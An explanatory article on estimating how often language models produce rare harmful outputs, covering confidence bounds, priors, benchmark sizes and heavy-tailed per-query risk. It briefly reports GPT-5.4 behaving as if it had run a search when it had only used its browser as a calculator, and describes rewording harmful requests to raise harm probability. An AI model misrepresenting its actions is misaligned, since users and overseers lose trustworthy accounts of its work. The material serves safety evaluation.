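# Estimating how often a language model produces rare harmful outputs

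## What is being estimated when a harmful output is rare?

Anyone releasing a large language model would like to know beforehand how often its replies will do harm, for instance by explaining how to make a toxic gas. If harm is common, a tester can run the model on a sample of inputs and count the harmful replies. Rare harm is harder to estimate because the released model handles far more inputs than any test does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of inputs and the number that deployed models process daily at billions. The statistical problem is to use the results of a small test to estimate how often harm will occur across the much larger number of inputs after release.

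A model that produces one harmful output per million queries will produce about 1,000 over a billion queries. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that is right 99.9% of the time with one that is right 99.999% of the time. Over a million queries, the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about 10 times, but a test of two hundred queries would most likely show no failures from either model.

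By mid-2025, ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests new models by having them replay recent conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that in its experiments this method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. With 2.5 billion daily messages, a behaviour at that limit would still occur 12,500 times a day.

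### Queries, outputs and the judge

A *query* is one input to the model, together with any system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and any earlier turns of the conversation. Queries come from a distribution, D, in which some kinds are common and others rare. For each query, the model samples an *output* one token (a fragment of text) at a time, picking each token at random according to probabilities it computes. The same query can therefore produce a refusal one time and a full answer another. A *judge*, which may be a person, a written rule or another model, then labels the output harmful or not.

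Chance therefore enters twice, in which query arrives and in which output the model samples for it. To keep the two apart, fix a query x and imagine sampling outputs for it without end. The share that the judge labels harmful is the *per-query harm probability*, p(x). Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability, while Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query risk. The *overall harm rate*, r, is the average of p(x) over the queries that the model will receive, with each query weighted by how often it arrives:

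r = Σ D(x) · p(x)

Most safety tests draw only one or a few outputs for each query. This gives poor evidence about any single p(x), because a query with p(x) = 0.001 will nearly always look the same as one with p(x) = 0, and repeated sampling does find harmful outputs from models that seem safe on the first try. One output per query is enough to estimate r, provided there are many queries and they are drawn from D. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI use this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations up to a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and use a grading model to label it. They report rates per 100,000 turns. For example, their grading model found that in 35.2 of every 100,000 production turns, GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

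Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, run small models at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token, so each query has one fixed output. Every p(x) is then 0 or 1, and r is the fraction of queries that produce the unwanted output. Estimating r from a sample is still difficult. When r is far below 1/n, a sample of n queries almost always contains no harmful outputs, which gives no way to tell a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from a rate of 10⁻²⁰.

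Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the two sources of chance as a sum of variances (the variance measures how widely a quantity scatters around its average). For a harmful-or-not label on one output from one randomly drawn query, the sum is

r(1 − r) = Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

where E stands for the average over queries. Var[p(x)] is the scatter that comes from which query arrives, and the other term is the scatter that comes from which output the model samples. Drawing more outputs per query shrinks only the scatter from outputs. A tester who samples a thousand outputs from each of ten queries knows those ten very well and the rest of D hardly at all.

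A model's harm rate depends on the sampling settings and on D, so a rate measured on a benchmark of openly harmful requests is not a rate for ordinary traffic. It also depends on the judge. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, counts every output as a failure unless the judge labels it safe and coherent, so gibberish raises the rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a model that answered 50 requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one successful jailbreak was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which of three automatic procedures scored those same answers, and about 42% by manual inspection. None of these percentages estimates p(x), because a request counts in full whether one of its 100 answers is harmful or all of them are.

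### Four targets

"Risk" in this literature can mean any of four quantities.

The overall harm rate r is the right rate for counting incidents. Multiplying r by the number of queries gives the expected number of harmful outputs, and Broadwater uses this calculation to project a test result to a deployment. The calculation is valid no matter how the queries are related to one another.

Where a single harmful output would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in n queries matters more. Here the relation between queries does count. Two events are *independent* when knowing how one turned out does not change the odds of the other. If n queries arrive independently and each receives one output, each passes without harm with probability 1 − r, and all n pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful output is therefore

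1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Jones and colleagues calculate the same chance for a particular set of queries by subtracting the product of the terms 1 − p(xᵢ) from 1. Averaging the result over independent draws of the queries gives the formula above. For example, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that an event with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

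The chance of at least one harmful output is easily confused with the expected number of harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day (n) at a rate of one in a million (r), and approximate the chance, 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, by nr, which equals 1. This approximation is good only when nr is well below 1. Here, nr is the average number of harmful outputs a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. The formula also assumes that outputs are independent, which is an idealisation. Broadwater relies on this assumption too, but calls it a modelling abstraction and warns that uncertainty estimates based on it may be optimistic.

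Another quantity to estimate is the largest p(x) among n queries, which Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk. They treat it as a proxy for the most effective jailbreak (an input written to get round a model's refusals) that will be used against a deployed model. Someone who has such a query can send it repeatedly.

The last quantity is the fraction of queries whose p(x) lies above some threshold τ. It counts queries that produce harm routinely and ignores those that do so very rarely. As a function of τ, this fraction is the *survival function* S(τ), which gives the share of a distribution above each value. A *quantile* does the inverse, giving the value that a chosen share of the distribution exceeds. For example, the top-1% quantile of p(x) is the level that only 1% of queries exceed. Angell and colleagues show that the largest p(x) among n independent queries exceeds τ with probability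 1 − (1 − S(τ))ⁿ.

How fast S falls as τ rises therefore matters a great deal. Under a *power law*, S is proportional to τ^(−α), where α is a positive constant, and every tenfold rise in τ divides the fraction by 10^α. Queries ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare if α = 1 and a hundred times as rare if α = 2. An exponential curve eventually falls faster, because it divides the fraction by a constant each time τ rises by a fixed amount, rather than each time τ is multiplied by a fixed factor. Since p(x) cannot exceed 1, a power law can describe its distribution only over a limited range. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes it tempting to extend the line beyond the data, and Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query from a related kind of straight line. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of that work, compares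 it to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold the water is further down.

### Two models with the same overall rate

Suppose two models both have r = 1 in 10,000. The even model has p(x) = 0.0001 for every query. The patchy model has p(x) = 0.5 for one query in 5,000 and p(x) = 0 for all the others. Each model receives 10,000 independent queries and produces one output per query.

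| Target | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 63% | 63% |
| Largest p(x) among the 10,000 queries | 0.0001 | 0.5 with probability 86%, otherwise 0 |
| Fraction of queries with p(x) above 0.1 | 0 | 1 in 5,000 |

The even model's worst query is very unlikely to produce a harmful output, but the model will more likely than not produce one within 10,000 queries. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where the combined risk could be high although no individual query had a high p(x). The patchy model has the same overall rate but a much worse worst case, because each of its bad queries produces a harmful output half the time. However, its developer has a specific fault to find and fix. In Miller's sum, the even model has no variance between queries, while differences between queries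 account for about half the patchy model's variance.

A model's failures can cluster heavily on certain inputs. Kim and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on many versions of one arithmetic word problem, and about 82% of its failures were on versions containing the fraction 2/7.

### The running example

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 queries independently from D and samples 100 outputs for each, or 100,000 in total. The model's true overall harm rate is 1 in 10,000, but the tester does not know this. The risk could be spread over the queries in any way. On average, the test yields 10 harmful outputs.

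Suppose the tester sees exactly 10 harmful outputs, so the estimate is r̂ = 10/100,000. This is correct, but the tester doesn't know that and needs to know how far off it might be. A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the sample to express this uncertainty. If many testers repeated the exercise with fresh samples, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain r. The textbook method, which Miller recommends for large samples, computes a standard error, √(r̂(1 − r̂)/n), and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. With n = 100,000, the standard error is about 0.00003, and the interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.6 harmful outputs per 10,000.

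Estimating a rare rate precisely takes many samples. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth as large takes about 10 million samples. The same relative precision in the running example would take a million outputs, ten times as many as the tester has.

Even the wide interval assumes 100,000 independent outputs, and Miller warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent. Pooling them would not distort the estimate for the even model, where every query carries the same risk, but it would be badly misleading for the patchy model. A sample of 1,000 queries usually contains none of the patchy model's bad queries, so the tester sees no harmful outputs. If the sample contains one bad query, the tester sees about 50 harmful outputs and estimates a rate five times too high.

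## What does a test with no harmful outputs show?

A model that rarely produces harmful outputs will usually produce none in a test of n queries. The estimated rate is then 0/n, or zero, which is probably too low for a model that will handle billions of queries. A tester can still put an upper bound on the true rate, r, by calculating how high it could be before a test with no harmful outputs would be surprising.

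### The rule of three

Suppose the tester draws n queries independently from D and samples one output for each. As before, all n outputs are harmless with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. This probability falls as r rises, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is approximately −r, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for any n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), as a rule to remember when a report gives a complication rate of zero.

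In the running example, a tester who keeps only one output from each of the 1,000 queries has 1,000 independent trials. The true rate is 1 in 10,000, so the test has about a 90% chance of finding no harmful outputs. If it finds none, the upper bound would be 3 in 1,000, which is correct but 30 times the true rate. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 7.5 million harmful outputs daily.

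As with any confidence interval, the 95% describes the method: if the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate of harmful outputs. Giving a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is below its bound would also require a prior belief about the model.

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed (95%) | Clean trials needed (99%) | Chance that 1,000 trials find nothing at this rate |
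|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 99.9% |

Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many clean trials. A model can also easily fail the test when its true rate is below the limit that the tester set. If the true rate is half the limit, a test of the size in the 95% column comes out clean only 22% of the time. If it is one-tenth of the limit, the test comes out clean 74% of the time.

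### Small counts

The textbook interval from the previous section is useless after a test with no harmful outputs, because its standard error is zero when r̂ is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. It also does badly when the test finds one or two harmful outputs. It assumes that the count varies symmetrically around its average, but a count with a small average cannot fall below zero and can easily be well above the average. It also estimates the spread from the observed count, so the interval is too narrow when the test happens to find too few harmful outputs.

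The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, avoids both faults by using binomial probabilities directly. For k harmful outputs in n trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The table gives both intervals for 100,000 independent trials, in harmful outputs per 100,000.

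| Harmful outputs seen | Textbook interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

The top row has 3.7 instead of the rule of three's 3 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When a test finds no harmful outputs, the lower limit is zero and can't be too high, so the one-sided bound of 3/n is the usual choice. The bottom row shows what the running example's result would be if all 100,000 outputs were independent.

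*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact interval to a result from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, while the textbook formula gives 0.03% to 2.4%. Both intervals are for the share of prompts rather than responses, because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

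*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tests several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each. At small sizes, only Bayesian and Wilson intervals contained the true value as often as they should. Wilson intervals recompute the standard error for each candidate rate. When harm is rare, the normal approximation's accuracy depends on the number of harmful outputs, so the minimum of "a few hundred datapoints" in the paper's title is the wrong check. In the table above, the approximation fails even with 100,000 trials because so few outputs are harmful.

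*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when harm is rare, the lower bound of an exact interval is often zero, and that raising it above zero takes an extremely large sample. A test of n samples with no harmful outputs is therefore compatible with any rate of harm from zero to about 3/n.

### Why a heavy tail leaves the bound intact

A bound computed from a few thousand ordinary queries provably holds even if a handful of queries carry most of the risk, as long as the queries are drawn independently and the model produces one output for each.

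Let Yᵢ be 1 if the i-th output is harmful and 0 otherwise. Once the query xᵢ is known, Yᵢ equals 1 with probability p(xᵢ). Before it is known, the probability is the average over all the queries that might have arrived:

P(Yᵢ = 1) = Σ D(x) · p(x) = r

The queries are independent and the model samples each output separately, so the Yᵢ are independent. Each Yᵢ is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise, so their total is binomial with n trials and rate r. The chance of a test with no harmful outputs is therefore exactly (1 − r)ⁿ, which depends on p(x) only through its average, r.

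The even and patchy models from the previous section illustrate this. A trial on the patchy model produces harm if it draws a bad query (1 in 5,000) and the output is then harmful (1 in 2), which gives the same 1 in 10,000 chance as the even model. For both models, a thousand trials produce no harmful outputs about 90% of the time. No observation here can exceed 1, so heavy tails don't pose the danger they do when a single observation can be enormous, as an insurance claim can.

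The proof holds only if each output comes from a fresh query, so the running example's 100 outputs per query do not count as 100,000 trials. It also bounds only the overall rate, r. That bound puts a weak limit on the share of dangerous queries. Queries with p(x) above τ contribute at least τ · S(τ) to r, so S(τ) cannot exceed r/τ. After 1,000 clean trials, fewer than about 0.6% of queries produce harm at least half the time. But 0.6% of a million queries is 6,000, and someone looking for a reliable jailbreak needs only one. A clean test may therefore be good evidence about the number of incidents in ordinary use, but it gives almost no information about the worst query.

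### How far a clean test should shift belief

Kaur measures the same evidence in another way, by how far it should move someone who is unsure whether the model is safe. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, an elevated rate r₁ and an acceptable rate r₀. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean test is its probability at r₁ divided by its probability at r₀:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀)]ⁿ

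The odds on r₁ after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test gave no evidence for either rate. Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, with r₁ = 0.1% and r₀ = 0.05%. The ratio is 0.77, so a tester who gave r₁ a 50% probability before the test should give it about 44% afterwards.

If the tester wants a clean result to divide the odds by some factor F, the number of trials needed is approximately

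n ≈ ln F / (r₁ − r₀)

Kaur sets F according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should require F = 100. If the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate, reaching that F requires 915 prompts with no harmful outputs for an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

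Rearranging the formula gives the smallest rate that N trials can certify, which is about 2 ln(F)/N when r₀ is again half of r₁. For 100,000 trials and a halving of the odds (F = 2), the limit is 1.4 in 100,000. At lower rates, even a clean run of all 100,000 trials changes the odds by less than a factor of two. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks at those rates and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare. The budget of 100,000 is also a choice, and a developer who can run a million trials lowers the limit tenfold.

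Kaur also calculates that one harmful output is stronger evidence than none when r₁ is below about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. A harmful output is twice as likely at r₁ as at r₀, but the other n − 1 clean outputs are less likely at r₁. In the example with 520 prompts, multiplying the two effects gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which shifts belief more than the 0.77 from a test with no harmful outputs. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100,000, one harmful output nearly doubles the odds that the rate is elevated, while a test with none barely changes them.

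At higher rates, the comparison is easy to misread. Kaur says that when the elevated rate is 1%, finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. At these rates, both results are evidence that the model is the safer one. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520, and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so seeing just one favours the lower rate. Finding none divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14, and finding one divides them by about 7. Kaur does state that above twice the crossing rate a single harmful output counts towards safety, but the paper's abstract describes finding none as "outweighing a single reproduced failure".

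### Two rates are not the whole range

The figure of 0.77 depends heavily on which two rates the tester compares. With the same 520 clean prompts and elevated rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.95 if the acceptable rate is raised to 0.09%, and 0.59 if it is lowered almost to zero. The ratio can go no lower, because at that point it is the chance that a model with a 0.1% rate passes the test. The 520 clean prompts are therefore weak evidence against a rate of 0.1% whatever the alternative is, so Kaur's conclusion about rare harm does not depend on the choice of 0.05%. Comparing the model with a harmless one instead of one half as harmful only halves the number of trials needed for the same likelihood ratio.

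Comparing only two nearby rates hides what the test shows about other rates. The same 520 prompts with no harmful outputs are strong evidence against a rate of 1%, since a model with that rate would pass the test only 0.5% of the time. An exact upper bound, here 0.57%, conveys this without the need to choose two rates in advance.

The formula also treats the trials as independent. When prompts are related, a test is more likely to produce no harmful outputs by luck, so Kaur recommends a separate interval that models how the prompts are grouped.

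Kaur's framework offers one way to avoid needing huge samples. Some red-team campaigns, in which people or programs adapt their attempts to the model's replies, may nearly always succeed against an unsafe model and nearly always fail against a safe one. If the success rates were 90% and 10%, one failed campaign would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Achieving the same reduction in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05% would take about 4,400 clean prompts. These success rates are invented for illustration, and measuring the real ones requires a reference model that is known to be unsafe. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. A failed campaign also can't be used to estimate r, because its queries don't come from ordinary traffic. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however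 many queries it contains.

### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur then compares these requirements with the sizes of eight public evaluation suites. The table lists five of them, with the chance that a model would produce no harmful outputs on each suite at two assumed rates of harmful output.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result at 1% | Chance of a clean result at 0.1% | 95% upper bound if clean |
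|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8% | 78% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4% | 73% | 1.0% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2% | 67% | 0.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 0.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12% | 0.14% |

A test with no harmful outputs needs at least 299 prompts to rule out a 1% rate of harm at the 5% significance level, and 2,995 to rule out a 0.1% rate. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, but none has 2,995. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 outputs, even the largest suite would miss it 98% of the time.

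Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. Kaur simulated tests of two models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and counted how often a standard significance test detected the difference. It did so in 23% of simulations with as many prompts as AdvBench, and in 59% with as many as SafetyBench. Detecting the difference 80% of the time requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

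Kaur's audit is a calculation from sample sizes and published estimates of harm rates, which are sparse. Kaur did not run the suites on any model. The suites also measure different things, since XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The audit still shows that a run with no harmful outputs on a suite of this size cannot support a claim about harm at a rate of 1 in 10,000, however good its prompts are.

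The bounds also don't carry over to ordinary use, because they apply to the distribution that the prompts came from. Kaur used a word-based similarity score to compare AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. This comparison provides little evidence about how well the benchmarks match real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

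Developers could at least publish the bound, which is easy to compute from k and n. In a preliminary look at nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact values for both.

### What a prior adds

A tester needs a *prior* to say that a model's rate r is below some value with 95% probability. The prior is a distribution that expresses belief about r before the test, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data. For a rate between 0 and 1, the convenient prior is Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). After n clean trials it becomes Beta(a, b + n), so b acts like a count of harmless outputs the tester imagined seeing before the test, and the clean test adds n to that count.

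The next table applies three priors to the same 1,000 trials with no harmful outputs. Statisticians often use either of the first two when they want to assume little. The third is for a tester who already expects a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

| Prior | 95% upper bound before the test | 95% upper bound after 1,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), every rate equally likely | 95% | 0.30% |
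| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 99.4% | 0.19% |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.030% | 0.027% |

The flat prior reproduces the rule of three almost exactly. The Jeffreys prior, which is also meant to express ignorance, gives a bound one-third lower because it puts more weight near zero. The confident tester's final bound is about 11 times lower than the flat prior's and 7 times lower than the Jeffreys prior's, but it was already almost that low before the test.

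*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against using priors meant to express ignorance when the count is zero, because such priors disagree with one another. It recommends putting real knowledge into the prior and reporting the whole resulting distribution, since a deliberately cautious bound can lead to poor decisions later. This is sound where knowledge exists, for instance from earlier versions of the same model. For a new model and a harm that nobody has measured, the prior could determine nearly the whole answer, and two honest testers could reach very different estimates. Reporting the exact bound alongside the Bayesian one lets readers see how much of the result came from the data.

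A prior also allows a direct prediction. Under the flat prior, after n clean trials the probability that the next m trials are clean as well is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean trials, the next 1,000 have about an even chance of being clean. The next million have a chance of about 0.1%.

### Software reliability and the limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem earlier with aircraft software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same prediction for running time instead of queries. If a program has run without failure for some period, and the observer knows nothing else about it, it has an even chance of running that long again without failure. To expect a program to run for a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

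Littlewood and Strigini then asked what prior would make a shorter test sufficient. In one of their examples, the target is a median of a million hours to the first failure, and the program runs for a thousand hours without failing. For an observer to be satisfied that the program meets the target, they must have believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that experience with earlier software could justify such confidence, because nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

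Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion by classical methods in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets it runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

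Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Frequent faults show up early, so the faults that remain after each repair are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from one command-and-control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated time between failures, and after 130 it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly the count of failure-free tests should restart from zero after each one.

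Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy, where a vote among separately written programs decides the output. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would occur if failures were independent. Measuring the rate of shared failures directly would take as much testing as before.

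Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 states that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These arguments apply only partly to language models. Flight software takes its inputs in real time, but a developer can run many copies of a language model at once, so collecting the three million clean outputs needed to rule out a rate of one in a million is mostly a question of money. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that the limit depends on how much testing someone can afford, and that faster computers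 had already moved it. They added that once testing is cheap, the doubt shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides that an output is correct. For a language model, the judge makes that decision. It would have to label all three million outputs, and it could make the test look clean by missing the harmful ones. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take three billion labelled outputs, more than the number of messages ChatGPT's users were sending in a day in mid-2025.

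## Which part of the data is heavy-tailed, and why does it matter?

The upper bound from a test that finds no harmful outputs holds only if each output comes from a fresh query. The running example's 100,000 outputs come from just 1,000 queries, so if a few queries account for most of the risk, the test can easily miss all of them.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its survival function falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Extreme values are rare, but far more common than under a bell curve. Papers on language models use the term for four quantities: high values of p(x) across queries, scores for how severe an output is, the weights that some sampling methods attach to outputs, and values of p(x) close to zero. Each leads to a different kind of error, and a heavy tail in one does not imply a heavy tail in another.

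### High harm probabilities

Jones and colleagues note that much of the risk after release often comes from the queries with the largest p(x). To give the running example this property, suppose that p(x) lies between 10⁻⁸ and 1, with a density proportional to p^(−1.5). (The area under the density over any range is the share of queries in that range.) The area under p^(−1.5) from 10⁻⁸ to 1 is 2(10⁴ − 1) = 19,998, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1:

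f(p) = p^(−1.5) / 19,998

The overall harm rate is the average of p under this density:

r = ∫ p · f(p) dp = 2(1 − 10⁻⁴) / 19,998 = 10⁻⁴

This is the same 1 in 10,000 as before. The fraction of queries above a value τ is

S(τ) = (τ^(−0.5) − 1) / 9,999

Setting S(τ) to one half gives a median of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so a typical query has about 1/2,500 of the average risk. The table divides the queries into four bands.

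| p(x) | Share of queries | Share of all harm | Average number in a test of 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 90% | 0.09% | 900 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 9% | 0.9% | 90 |
| 10⁻⁴ to 0.01 | 0.9% | 9% | 9 |
| 0.01 to 1 | 0.09% | 90% | 0.9 |

About 90% of harmful outputs come from the 0.09% of queries with p(x) above 0.01. The chance that 1,000 random queries include none of these is (1 − 0.0009)^1000, or about 41%. When that happens, the estimate is typically about ten times too low, because the remaining queries have an average p(x) of only 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁴ for all queries.

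The usual confidence interval understates the uncertainty. If the tester sees one harmful output and treats all 100,000 outputs as independent, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000, which excludes the true rate of 10.

In the other 59% of tests, the estimate averages about 1.6 in 10,000, which is too high. Over many repetitions, the high and low estimates average out to the true rate, but a developer usually runs the test once.

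### How widely p(x) varies in real models

Angell and colleagues measured this variation in five open-weight models. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, added no jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1. A judge model scored each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they took one output per request at temperature 0.

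| Model | Requests with a harmful output: one output at temperature 0 | Requests with a harmful output: 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in sampling setting as well as number of outputs, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole difference. But the share also rose steadily with the number of samples, as small, nonzero values of p(x) would produce. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more once each request had been sampled over 1,000 times.

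Judge errors could also inflate the right-hand column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would find a "harmful" output for 63% of requests even if a model never produced one. Olmo-3-7B's share of 17.9% suggests that this judge does better. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, a rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have made that share higher. The judge could still make more mistakes on other models' outputs.

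Ten thousand samples are too few to measure the smallest values of p(x), so Angell and colleagues estimated those values by sampling from an altered, less safe version of each model and correcting for the alteration. They used this method to study how much the wording of a request matters. xAI's Grok-3 rewrote 309 of the requests 25 times each and refused to rewrite the other four, which concerned biological hazards. The rewrites generally kept the original meaning and were not intended as jailbreaks.

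Rewording could change p(x) by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, these were the estimates:

| Model | p(x), original wording | p(x), most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

Comparing one original with the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect of a typical rewrite, and because the estimates are noisy, the highest also tends to be too high. Angell and colleagues therefore sampled 100 outputs directly from the unaltered models for 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful output for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewrites. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. This means noise in the estimates cannot explain the whole difference.

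These experiments show that p(x) varies over many orders of magnitude, but this does not by itself establish a power law, because a bell curve in the logarithm of p(x) can be just as wide. For example, a bell curve with the running example's median and a standard deviation of 1.72 powers of ten would put 0.085% of queries above 0.01, close to that example's 0.09%. Above 0.1, it would put only 0.010%, compared with 0.022%. Two distributions that agree where there is data can therefore differ by a factor of two one power of ten higher. The experiments also used only harmful requests rather than a sample of ordinary traffic.

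### Why a probability follows a power law only over a range

When τ is well below 1, the running example's survival function S(τ) is close to τ^(−0.5)/9,999, a power law with α = 0.5. Each tenfold rise in τ divides the fraction of queries with probabilities above τ by about 3.2. As τ approaches 1, the fraction falls faster because no probability can exceed 1, so S(τ) must reach zero there. S(τ) is 10% below the power law at τ = 0.01 and 71% below it at τ = 0.5. The power law also cannot continue down to zero, because the area under the density, which is proportional to p^(−1.5), would be infinite.

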